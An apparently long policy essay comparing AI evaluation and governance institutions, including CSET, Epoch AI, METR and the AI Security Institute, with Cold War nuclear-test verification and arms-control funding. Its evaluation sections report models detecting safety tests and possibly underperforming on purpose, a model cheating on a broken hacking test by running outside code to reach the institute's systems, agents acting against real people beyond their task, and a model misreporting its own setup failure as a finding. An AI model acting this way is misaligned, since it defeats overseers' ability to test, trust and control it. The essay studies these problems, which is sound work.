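A regulator could not decide what to do from the trial alone. Without misreporting it, a company could cite the main result as evidence that its models are safe, and a critic could cite the intermediate steps as evidence that they are not. Experts also disagree about how much uplift would be too much. Multiplying a tiny chance by 1.4 might not matter if three people try, but it could matter a great deal if thousands do. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. The models were already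 out of date when the results appeared, and people are getting better at using AI models.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy. The benchmark has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

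The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8 percent. The gap was far larger for weaker models. One solved almost every family at least once but was consistent on fewer than a fifth.

For the best models, much of the fall is what independent mistakes would produce. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89 percent of the time (0.97^4) and complete a job with 20 such steps only 54 percent of the time. A single-try score can therefore be accurate and still mislead an employer who wants to leave the model unsupervised.

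Someone worried about misuse should do the opposite calculation, because a criminal who can try again after every failure needs only one success. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. A security official should therefore look at the model's best performance, even though the employer may be reading the same test results for its worst.

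The percentages are weak evidence of how models handle easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures that people would find absurd. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it makes models seem less dependable than they would on a random sample of easy questions. The researchers work for Google, whose models were among those they tested.

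### Models held to an employee's standard

Epoch AI avoided part of the validity problem by testing models on its own work. In October 2026 its staff gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards they apply to human employees. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

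Hong, Burnham and Bye say Epoch AI would have rejected each of those pieces of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was studying. A manager who did not check the setup could have published a false result.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

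Grading by hand has errors of its own. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) collects evidence on human examiners, including a British medical exam in which differences in strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. In a study of computing courses, 28 graders who shared a marking guide hardly agreed. With only 11 tasks in the October round, a few lenient or harsh decisions could have noticeably changed a model's average, but they are unlikely to explain why every model fell short.

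Epoch AI removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The score could lead directly to this decision because the test was the job itself. Evaluators can't test a model's ability to start an epidemic in the same way, so for the gravest dangers they have to use substitutes and argue about how well these match the real task.

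### When the model notices the test

An AI model may conclude from its instructions and surroundings that it is being tested, and this may affect the result in a way that a patient's knowledge of a thermometer does not. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

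The figure weakens the usual inference from a test, although a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that suspects a test may behave exactly as it otherwise would. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 of a tester's scenarios. If the scenarios fairly represent real use, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the model misbehaves less than 0.3 percent of the time. If the model suspected a test in 960 of them, and the tester trusts only the other 40, that upper limit rises to about 7 percent at the same confidence level.

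Even that may be too generous, because the 40 scenarios are not a random sample and a model might notice a test without mentioning it. But if a model suspects it is being tested almost as often in ordinary use, its behavior in tests could still be a fair guide. To settle this, evaluators would have to compare the same model's behavior in tests and in real use, and they mostly depend on the companies for data on real use.

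If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behavior is weaker evidence of how it will behave otherwise, and companies need that evidence before a release. Bad behavior is still informative, since there is little reason to expect the model to behave better when it doesn't suspect a test. Capability tests are vulnerable too, because a model could deliberately underperform to appear harmless.

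Anthropic's model is probably not an isolated case. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind the British finding, concludes that many properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

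Models sometimes cheat as well. The AI Security Institute describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because its staff had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems, though it did no damage. A model that cheats successfully can earn a high score without having the skill being tested.

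### What the seismologists had

Scientists who monitored nuclear tests also had to use indirect signs to infer something hidden, but they could rely on physics. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground first moves outward in some directions and inward in others. Seismologists therefore knew what to look for before they had many examples. AI researchers have scaling laws that predict a model's average error, but no theory that predicts which dangerous tasks a new model will be able to do.

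Seismologists could also calibrate their instruments. The American government knew the yields of its own explosions, so its scientists could compare them with the signals recorded at each station. An AI evaluator almost never has a model already known to be dangerous or safe, so cannot check the test against the right answer.

Calibration let seismologists state a monitoring system's errors, such as how many earthquakes a year it might mistake for a small explosion. Even in the dispute Barth describes, each side could see which data and formula the other had used to get its number. People who disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous often can't trace their disagreement so precisely.

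The people who had to decide also understood the number, since generals knew what a kiloton could do. While the test-ban talks were still going on, *Vela Uniform, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions* explained that better detection directly affected whether the United States would sign a treaty.

Seismologists also had to worry about deception, because a government testing a bomb knew that others were monitoring and could try to hide the explosion. Bethe could calculate how much setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity might muffle the seismic signal, and diplomats could then argue about whether the risk was tolerable. Nobody can yet calculate how far a model's test results might understate its abilities if the model itself detects the test.

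Much of this knowledge came from a government program. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) dates the program's start to September 2, 1959, when the Defense Department, on the advice of an expert panel, began to fund research on detecting foreign nuclear explosions. The money went through the Pentagon's advanced research agency, now called DARPA. The program became known as Vela, and its work on underground tests was called Vela Uniform. Vela Uniform cost about $10 million in its first fiscal year. In the next, it was spending at an annual rate of $66 million, more than any other earth science project in the United States.

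The money paid for things that individual professors could not have built. According to DARPA's *Vela*, the agency oversaw a worldwide network of standardized seismographs in the 1960s and 1970s, so scientists could directly compare records from different countries. The agency also ran workshops, funded research abroad and encouraged researchers in different countries to work together. Seismology was an established science before Vela, but the program gave the study of underground explosions its own data and a community of specialists, and provided the technical basis for later American positions in test-ban talks.

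### Where evaluation stands in 2026

AI evaluators have begun to check one another's benchmarks. In October 2026 Epoch AI started publishing reviews of benchmark quality, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief*. Later that month it graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and could not judge four others because their makers had published too little information. The results suggest that people often quote scores whose validity nobody but the benchmark's makers can check, though eight benchmarks are too few to describe the whole field, and Epoch AI makes benchmarks itself. Its own tests also have problems. GPT-6 Astra found an unexpected way to break one based on a board game.

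Reliability is easier to measure, because testers only have to repeat the questions, but they often don't. Kelly and colleagues found few leading benchmarks that measure consistency over repeated runs or over variants of a question, and none that covers both across basic text and image tasks.

Some evaluators now estimate their errors much as a seismologist would. When the AI Security Institute built a monitor to detect cheating, its staff tested it on examples they had already identified by hand and estimated how many it missed. They revised it to reduce false alarms, then reported the number of cases it detected as a minimum. The staff thus calibrated the monitor against known cases, but only for cheating, which a person can recognize in the records.

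Common tools are spreading too. The AI Security Institute had already released its testing software, Inspect, when it agreed with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 to work together on best practices. In June it began to publish more of the code behind its evaluations. Shared software helps in the way standardized seismographs did, since a second team can repeat a test under the same conditions, but repeating a test doesn't show whether it was a good one.

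Testing models safely is an unsolved practical problem, because a model in a hacking test takes actions, unlike a seismograph, which only records. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it was able to resume most of its evaluations by October. The agents had internet access because real attackers have it, so making such a test safer can make it less realistic, and perhaps easier for a model to recognize as a test.

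The comparison with seismology is a little unfair to a field this young. Seismologists had very little data when they started, and five years after Geneva they still had not made a ban on underground tests possible. The AI Security Institute is three years old. In 2026 alone, researchers published a randomized laboratory trial, a benchmark of consistency, and a test based on real jobs. Evaluators can also run thousands of experiments on a model in a day, while seismologists had to wait for an earthquake or a nuclear test. Evaluators are probably developing their methods faster than the seismologists did.

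But earthquakes in 1970 were much the same as earthquakes in 1958, so every record added to what seismologists already had. AI models change faster, so evaluators have to start again much more often. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of games at its basic difficulty. The results of the Boston laboratory trial came out almost six months after it ended. Unless evaluators learn to apply results from one model to the next, their most careful measurements will usually describe models that people no longer use.

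## CSET and other centers that combine technical and policy staff

Among today's AI organizations, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington looks most like a successor to the Cold War programs. It opened in the School of Foreign Service in January 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on global health and the risks of advanced AI. Georgetown announced it as the country's largest center for AI and policy.

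CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. He thought demand for policy analysis of AI had grown much faster than supply. Doty and Bundy had feared in the 1970s that the country would run out of arms control experts, but AI policy had never had enough experts.

### How CSET started

Most of the founding team came from government, several of them from intelligence. Dewey Murdick, who ran data science, had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science in the CIA's open-source branch. Helen Toner had advised Open Philanthropy on AI and then studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing. Michael Sulmeyer had worked on arms control at the Pentagon and had run a cybersecurity project at the Harvard center that Doty founded. His career gives CSET a slight link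 to the older programs, but none of these founders was a leading scientist who took up policy, as Bethe and Panofsky were.

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the reasons for the grant. The foundation thought that national security officials were too concerned with technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents or arms races, and wanted them to have advisers who took those risks seriously. It also worried that useful advice might not be possible yet and that drawing attention to AI might bring on regulation too early. The case for the grant depended heavily on Matheny, and the foundation said it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

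He left for the White House in 2021. Murdick took over, and Open Philanthropy increased its funding. When CSET announced the increase that August, it had more than 50 full-time staff, had published more than 120 reports and had over $100 million in total funding through 2025. Murdick said the money let researchers choose important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. The Ford Foundation's grants did much the same for the arms control programs.

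Toner succeeded Murdick in September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). She testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee as interim director in April 2026 and became permanent director in June.

### Staff and research program

CSET has shrunk somewhat, from the 63 full-time staff reported in CSET (2023) to the 49 staff now listed in CSET's *Our Team*, which also lists seven nonresident or affiliated researchers. Twelve of the 49 have data, software or survey jobs, including data scientists, software engineers and a machine learning engineer. Staff have a little more technical knowledge than their job titles suggest. Toner, for example, has a degree in chemical engineering.

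The data team cleans, links and classifies large collections of documents. CSET's *Who We Are* reports nearly 60 datasets ready for analysis. A translation manager handles foreign-language documents, most of them Chinese. By 2023 CSET had translated 510 documents and published 192 of them. A September 2026 job notice, CSET's *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*, describes how technical and policy staff are supposed to work together. The head of a research area plans each data project with the data team, and they agree at the start on the data needed, the time the team will spend and the risks.

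In 2022 CSET launched the Emerging Technology Observatory, which turns some of these data into free public tools. The Map of Science groups related research papers so users can see which fields exist and which are growing. Scout summarizes Chinese technology news using machine translation, language models and human reviewers. The Supply Chain Explorer shows which chipmaking steps China can now do and where the United States is still ahead.

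CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists four priorities for 2026: the American and Chinese technology industries, American national security agencies' use of AI, a project called ATLAS that uses language models to extract information from scientific papers, and the security and governance of the most advanced AI. CSET has also studied AI that automates AI research, which its staff found was a common topic among insiders but largely missing from policy debates. In 2025 it held a closed workshop to identify where experts disagreed and which data would help resolve those disagreements.

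That workshop is close to what Open Philanthropy had in mind in 2019. Much of CSET's other work is about competition with China. CSET called its first spring symposium *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*, which is odd because its original funder thought Washington cared too much about winning. CSET can fairly reply that officials listen to advisers who work on the problems those officials face. Nacht made a similar argument for the Harvard center, which he said was credible because it annoyed both hawks and doves.

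### One study, from purchase records to Congress

CSET's studies of Chinese military purchasing are a good way to judge what its technical staff contribute. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its requests for bids and its contract awards. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 CSET report, started with more than 66,000 of these records from 2020 and analyzed 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. At five minutes a record, one person working full time would have needed nearly three years to read them all.

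The next year, CSET's *Silicon Twist* used purchase records to study where the PLA got its AI chips. It identified 97 chips, nearly all designed by American companies, and found no contract for a Chinese-designed one.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, used awards from 2023 and 2024 to ask who was selling AI to the PLA. Beijing has long wanted civilian companies to supply the military, a policy known as military-civil fusion. Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick study the Chinese military, and Daniel Chou is a data scientist. They worked in six steps:

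1. A list of Chinese keywords, such as "machine learning" and "swarm," picked out the documents that might be relevant.
2. Longer keyword lists sorted those documents by title into AI-related and other purchases.
3. An OpenAI language model separately judged each document against a written definition of "AI-related."
4. Where the keywords and the model disagreed, a person read the document and decided.
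5. The model extracted the price, the bidders and the winner, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.
6. The researchers looked up every organization with at least two contracts, credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies, and classified each owner.

This left 2,857 awards. Of the 338 organizations that won at least two, nearly three-quarters were "nontraditional vendors," companies that report no state ownership. These vendors won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. But 11 of the 15 largest suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defense sector.

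The data team made a study of this size possible. It also made the study easier to check, because McFaul and colleagues published the keywords and named the language model. But both filters could wrongly include an ordinary server, since the longer keyword list included words as common as "data," "software" and "server," and the written definition covered hardware that "may" enable AI.

The most interesting finding depends on the China specialists' work. A company counts as nontraditional if it does not report state ownership, but McFaul and colleagues accept that many such companies almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state. The true share of independent suppliers is therefore probably lower than the share counted as nontraditional. The report also mistakenly gives the rise in awards between the same months of 2023 and 2024, from 1,039 to 1,249, as 16 percent, but it is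 20 percent.

The study also required different technical knowledge from Bethe's. He could explain why a radar would have trouble telling a warhead from a decoy. A contract award shows that the PLA paid for a system to control a swarm of drones, but not whether the system works.

CSET publicized the report well. The *Wall Street Journal* covered it as an exclusive, and in October 2025 Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, gave the main speech at a CSET conference partly based on it. McFaul and Bresnick were less cautious in *Foreign Policy* than the report had been. They wrote that the data left "little doubt" that military-civil fusion was now a reality, but the report had said it was unclear whether the policy was responsible for the pattern. The report had also put the contracts with a stated price at $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of a military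 budget of several hundred billion dollars a year.

In April 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee was about to discuss a package of bills on chip exports, McFaul and Bresnick argued in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that the PLA benefits from American computing power both by buying American chips and by using models that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek trained on them. Their evidence came from PLA purchasing records, in which they had found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware since 2023. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which the United States does not allow China to buy. Other units wanted DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles or to help with "psychological attack."

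The requests don't show what was delivered, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot tell how many American chips the PLA uses. Sixteen chips is also a small number. At the speeds used earlier for compute accounting, they would need about 50 years to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A smuggler could carry that many, so export controls would struggle to stop such purchases. The argument about Chinese models is stronger, because training those models takes thousands of chips, which are much harder to smuggle. If the controls slow DeepSeek, they also slow the PLA units that use its models.

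### How much influence CSET has had

CSET says the 2025 report informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China. That is plausible given Moolenaar's interest, but Congress also had similar evidence from other groups. In December 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which Moolenaar chairs, cited Epoch AI's figures on computing clusters. In a letter to the Secretary of Commerce a month later, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) used Chinese military purchasing records to link DeepSeek to the PLA and credited them to the Jamestown Foundation, another Washington research group.

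Government policy also moved in the other direction in December 2025, when the Trump administration opened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports a House committee's finding that officials approved the sale of nearly 900,000 chips in six months, including some to companies on the Pentagon's list of suspected military-backed firms. CSET could supply Congress with evidence, but the administration made the decision and had other priorities.

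In 2020, CSET explained why AI chips mattered, a year before chip shortages made the news. Its director later said its research on the supply chain laid part of the groundwork for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidized American chip factories. Pressure from chip companies, the shortage and fear of China were also strong reasons to pass the law, so CSET's share is impossible to measure.

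CSET reported more than 300 briefings and eight testimonies in 2023, which show how busy its staff were. Citations are better evidence of influence because other people chose to make them. By 2021, the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had all cited CSET's research, though the commission's citations are weaker evidence because Matheny was one of its members.

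The most convincing evidence of CSET's influence is the government jobs its staff have taken. Saif Khan, who wrote much of CSET's early chip research, was working on technology at the National Security Council when the United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Other former staff had gone to the White House science office and to Congress. Researchers who take government jobs bring their analysis with them, though it is hard to know what they would have advised without having worked at CSET. Doty and Nacht had the same trouble judging their own center's influence in 1982.

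### Three kinds of technical work

Technical staff in AI governance do at least three jobs. Many analyze data about the technology. CSET's staff, for example, count contracts, papers and chips. Some engineer new tools, such as the guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne describe for checking an AI chip's work. Evaluators test the AI models themselves.

CSET's methods owe at least as much to open-source intelligence as to arms control scholarship. Analysis in the Cold War university programs relied more on physics than on large collections of documents. An MIT working group, for example, could calculate what a submarine-launched missile would do on a low trajectory without seeing one fly. The older study most like CSET's work is Cornell's open-source project on the air war in Indochina. An even closer match is the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a government organization that monitored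 foreign broadcasts and publications for American officials and with which Hannas once worked.

Engineers outside the arms control programs built most of the verification tools. Vela paid for the seismograph network, and the weapons laboratories built instruments for the satellites that monitored for nuclear tests. Princeton is a partial exception. In 1989 von Hippel helped organize an experiment that measured radiation from a nuclear warhead on a Soviet cruiser, and in 2014 Princeton physicists helped design a way to confirm that a warhead was genuine without learning how it was made. Work on AI verification hardware is divided similarly today. A policy center may write about a tamper-proof enclosure, but a hardware laboratory has to build it and try to break into it.

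The older programs could not test the weapons they studied, because only the weapons laboratories and the armed forces could explode a warhead or launch a missile, and they kept most of the results to themselves. Outside physicists worked from published figures and physical laws. But anyone can test an AI model once a company has released it, often for the price of a subscription, so a small nonprofit can discover things about it that its builders missed.

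CSET does little engineering or testing of its own. Its Foundational Research Grants program, which Toner used to run, pays outside researchers instead, and has supported work on protecting AI systems from attack and on letting outsiders examine systems that companies keep private. This is reasonable for a policy center, but it means that CSET has the second of the seven features, scientists working beside policy scholars, mainly in data analysis.

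### Other hosts

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford is probably closer to the Cold War model. Its director, the political scientist Robert Trager, wrote the catalog of open problems with Reuel and colleagues, many of whom are computer scientists. In 2026 the group published work on how AI developers should manage risk and on the future of the international AI summits, so it covers both technical standards and diplomacy.

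The Centre for the Governance of AI also began at Oxford, and Toner was affiliated with it while she lived in Beijing. It left the university in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit. Heim and Koessler wrote their study of compute thresholds there. The centre does research much as a university group would and runs short fellowships for newcomers.

RAND is far older and larger than any of these. It is a nonprofit that grew out of an Air Force project in the 1940s, and it still runs research centers for the Defense Department. In 1959 one of its physicists, Albert Latter, worked out the large-cavity theory that Bethe helped present to the Soviet scientists. Matheny became RAND's president in 2022, and it has since built a substantial group on AI and security. In 2024 its researchers described five levels of protection against the theft of AI models, the lowest meant to stop amateur hackers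 and the highest meant to stop the most capable governments. RAND employed physicists, engineers and political scientists together long before the university programs did, but it was a government contractor, and Bundy wanted independent institutions to do arms control research.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is a small nonprofit think tank in Washington, founded in 2023. In 2024 it published an early analysis of location checks for AI chips, before Congress took up the idea. Its researchers study hardware to recommend policies but do not build the devices themselves.

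Epoch AI and METR are nonprofits with mostly technical staff. Epoch AI analyzes data and tests models, and its work includes estimating how many chips exist and reviewing the quality of benchmarks. It is not mainly a policy group, but its work reaches officials. Heim, who wrote about compute thresholds at the Centre for the Governance of AI, also co-wrote the Epoch AI analysis that the House committee cited. The field is small enough that one person can easily work with several of these institutions.

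METR, in Berkeley, concentrates on testing AI models. Its best-known measure, from 2025, is the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, where length means how long a skilled person would need. METR found that this length had been doubling about every seven months. Legislators can understand this figure more easily than a benchmark score, although it comes mainly from software tasks. METR depends on companies' cooperation to test models before release.

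The Institute for Security and Technology, another nonprofit, launched the Perry-Shultz Center for Technology & Strategic Stability in September 2026. Its subjects include how governments will use AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. It is named partly after William Perry, who had wanted Stanford's center to combine the disciplines better.

### What a university gives and costs

Georgetown gave CSET, from the start, a respected name and a source of recruits that a new nonprofit would have to develop on its own. In 2023 CSET had 37 Georgetown interns, some of whom will presumably go on to work in the field. Its location in Washington lets officials attend seminars at lunchtime. The university's name also makes it easier to present advice as nonpartisan, which matters because CSET wants both parties to invite it to testify.

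The Stanford, Princeton and MIT programs could recruit physicists from nearby departments. CSET is in a school of foreign service, which has diplomats, historians and former officials but no laboratories, so it had to hire its technical staff from outside. That may be one reason many of them work on data about AI, which needs little equipment, and few work on chips or models.

A university can also hesitate to back researchers who anger someone powerful. After Anna Puglisi wrote a CSET report about the Chinese genetics company BGI, the company threatened to sue for libel. According to the encyclopedia article *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Georgetown at first refused to cover her legal risk. In September 2024, after she had told a House committee about the threats, the university said it fully stood behind the report and was prepared to defend its authors. Georgetown's size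 helped Puglisi only once its administrators decided to back her. A small nonprofit might have done so sooner, but a long lawsuit could have bankrupted it.

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the Centre for the Governance of AI began, closed in April 2024. By the institute's own account, the Faculty of Philosophy had barred it from fundraising or hiring since 2020 and then decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The Centre had left three years earlier and kept growing. A university can survive the loss of any single donor, which a nonprofit rarely can, but it can also close a center that donors still want to support.

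The best host depends on the kind of technical work. Evaluators have to test new models within days and hire engineers whom AI companies also want, so an independent nonprofit probably suits them better than a university with slow hiring and fixed pay scales. Hardware verification needs laboratories, which large universities have and most nonprofits lack. Data analysis can be done almost anywhere, though a university also has students who can learn by doing it.

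## Who pays, and whether there are lasting careers

CSET is part of Georgetown, but outside donors pay for it, as was the case with Doty's center at Harvard. In March 1973 the Ford Foundation's board set aside $4.5 million, more than $30 million in today's dollars, for research and teaching on arms control and international security. Harvard received $3 million, and Cornell received $400,000 for five years. Bundy made the program a personal priority and bypassed most of the foundation's usual procedures, so the money went out quickly. Harvard supported 11 fellows in the first year and 21 in the second, and more than 400 people were fellows there over the next quarter century.

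### The Cornell endowment

Ford did not intend to keep funding Cornell's Peace Studies Program. In 1978, as Cornell's first grant ran out, the foundation offered $500,000 toward an endowment, which Cornell would invest so that the income could support the program. Cornell had to add $250,000 to the endowment and promise the program $30,000 a year from the university's own budget, rising over time. At a 5 percent annual payout, the endowment would have yielded $37,500 a year, so the university's annual payment would have nearly doubled the program's income from the deal.

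Cornell never made the annual payments. It gave the program some office space and administrative help, but less of both over time. Its president had also told Bundy that the university would look for more endowment money, and in 1983 a vice president drafted a memo suggesting that Cornell might be "delinquent" on that too. Later attempts to get the administration to acknowledge its obligations, the last in 2016, failed. Bundy had left Ford in 1979, the foundation had turned to social justice and education in the United States, and nobody there seems to have held Cornell to its promises. The program survived, and its weekly seminar, which the first Ford grant helped pay for, still runs.

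### MacArthur's money

The MacArthur Foundation entered the field in 1984. The following June, Physics Today's *MacArthur doubles the money for research on arms control* described a program of $25 million over three years. The program roughly doubled foundation spending on international security, to perhaps $17 million a year, or about $50 million in today's dollars.

The MacArthur program gave Harvard, MIT and Stanford $250,000 a year each to use much as they liked. The largest grant, $6.24 million, paid for 34 fellowships a year for five years, nearly all for people just before or after their doctorate. Jerome Wiesner, a former president of MIT who helped design the program, said that security programs had never had enough money, "except for those that are captive of the Defense Department." Ruth Adams, who ran the program for its first seven years, gave $133 million to 655 recipients.

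When the Cold War ended, most of the large foundations lost interest. MacArthur stayed but spread its money over other subjects, including migration and the environment. Physics Today's *MacArthur Pumps Funds Into Science Policy Positions* (2003) reports that a crash in technology shares shrank many foundations' assets, and that two of the remaining funders stopped funding international security altogether in the autumn of 2001. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, whose only income came from AOL Time Warner stock, lost millions of dollars and stopped considering unsolicited proposals.

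By then the field was also short of people. Von Hippel told Physics Today that he knew of no new American faculty appointment in science and security since the end of the Cold War. Judith Reppy of Cornell said her program had no doctoral students working on nuclear weapons. Von Hippel said physics departments did not regard the analysis of nuclear weapons policy as physics. The head of the Illinois program said that scientists who worked across disciplines had trouble getting tenure.

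### The 2003 plan to renew the field

In 2003 the MacArthur Foundation committed more than $50 million over six years to bring scientists and engineers into work on weapons of mass destruction. Its president, Jonathan Fanton, said the country needed "a successor generation." The first grants included more than $12 million for nine American universities. Smaller sums went to centers in Britain, Russia and China, and almost $8 million went to policy institutes.

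The university grants were meant to create 10 tenured posts for scientists and engineers and 100 temporary places for mid-career scientists and postdoctoral researchers. An established scientist could try policy research for three months to a year without giving up a laboratory career. Younger people could take fellowships. The foundation expected them to become candidates for the tenured posts later, and the new professors would then have students of their own.

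MacArthur paid for three years, and the universities agreed to keep the tenured posts after that, even without further grants. Georgia Tech, for example, received $1.248 million and was supposed to gain a tenured professor. In March, Physics Today counted five tenured posts in the plan. MacArthur later announced ten, after increasing its grants to Princeton and MIT.

The plan was better than its execution, because many universities used the money for posts they already had. Some did so openly. Harvard's grant, for example, was for continuing six existing fellowships. But when a university puts a grant toward an existing professor's salary, it frees its own money for something else, and a foundation in Chicago could not easily tell whether the field had gained anyone. Cornell, which had ignored its promise to Ford, kept this one and, with its provost's support, created a new post shared between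 the Peace Studies Program and the Department of Science and Technology Studies.

### MacArthur leaves

In 2015 the MacArthur Foundation changed its approach and made nuclear weapons one of its "big bets," large programs with a goal and a deadline. It wanted a more stable system of nuclear agreements by 2025 and a negotiated deal on weapons-usable uranium and plutonium by 2030. By 2020 it had made 228 grants worth $100.8 million. The evaluation it published in February 2021 found no "clear line of sight" to those goals. The evaluation found that grantees had produced many credible proposals and some small policy gains, but that nuclear agreements were considerably weaker than in 2015, partly because of tensions between governments and weakening American leadership.

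The MacArthur Foundation decided in late 2020 to wind down its nuclear security program, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, which quotes grantees calling the exit "a big blow." The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* counts 52 closing grants totaling $30 million.

The evaluation warns readers not to treat it as a judgment on the nuclear field. It would be a poor measure of the field because researchers can do good work while governments abandon treaties. MacArthur also had a new president by mid-2020, and its lead nuclear program officer had just left, so nobody inside was defending the program. The foundation's interest, like Ford's, had depended heavily on a few people.

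Nobody has fully replaced the roughly $20 million a year that MacArthur had been spending. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reports that a group of funders planned grants of at least $500,000 each. James McKeon of the Carnegie Corporation told Axios that success in nuclear policy "means long-term investment."

### Where the AI money comes from

AI safety and governance have far more money. The main funder, Open Philanthropy, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026, or about $11 million a day, compared with $10.2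 million in total for the nuclear consortium.

These totals greatly overstate what goes to technical AI governance. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that the foundation's technical safety team alone gave $157 million in 2025, much of it presumably for research on making models behave better. Estimates for other funders have the same problem. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives these rough figures for the larger ones:

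| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |

Including a few smaller funders, the estimates total about $554 million for 2025 and $1.78 billion for 2026. Coefficient's share would fall from 72 percent to 56 percent. These figures may count some grants twice because funders also give to each other. The only new big funder is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that the others have been around for years and that AI's growing prominence has attracted few new ones.

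Some of these funders support work close to technical AI governance. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, is interested in certifying data centers and building controls into hardware. Founders Pledge gave $63,000 to a group that makes results from different model evaluations comparable. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, has adopted the group's data format.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance listed technical AI governance first among six subjects. A first grant would usually be $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. The call closed in January 2026 because the foundation wanted its staff to look for gaps and recruit people to fill them. Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grants, names technology for verifying agreements as one of dozens of projects he wants somebody to start (*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked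 on grantmakers*, 2026). So lack of money is not holding back verification research at this funder.

Governments have paid for much less AI verification research than they did for verification research in the Cold War. Britain's ARIA commissioned Petrie and Aarne's study of chip hardware, but no government appears to have started anything on the scale of Vela, the American program on detecting nuclear tests. Vela was spending $66 million a year on detecting underground tests, roughly $700 million in today's dollars. That is more than all the funders in the bulletin combined gave to AI safety in 2025. Public funding can also end. The Pentagon's Minerva program, which began paying university social scientists for security research in 2008, awarded $46.8 million in 2024 and closed in 2025.

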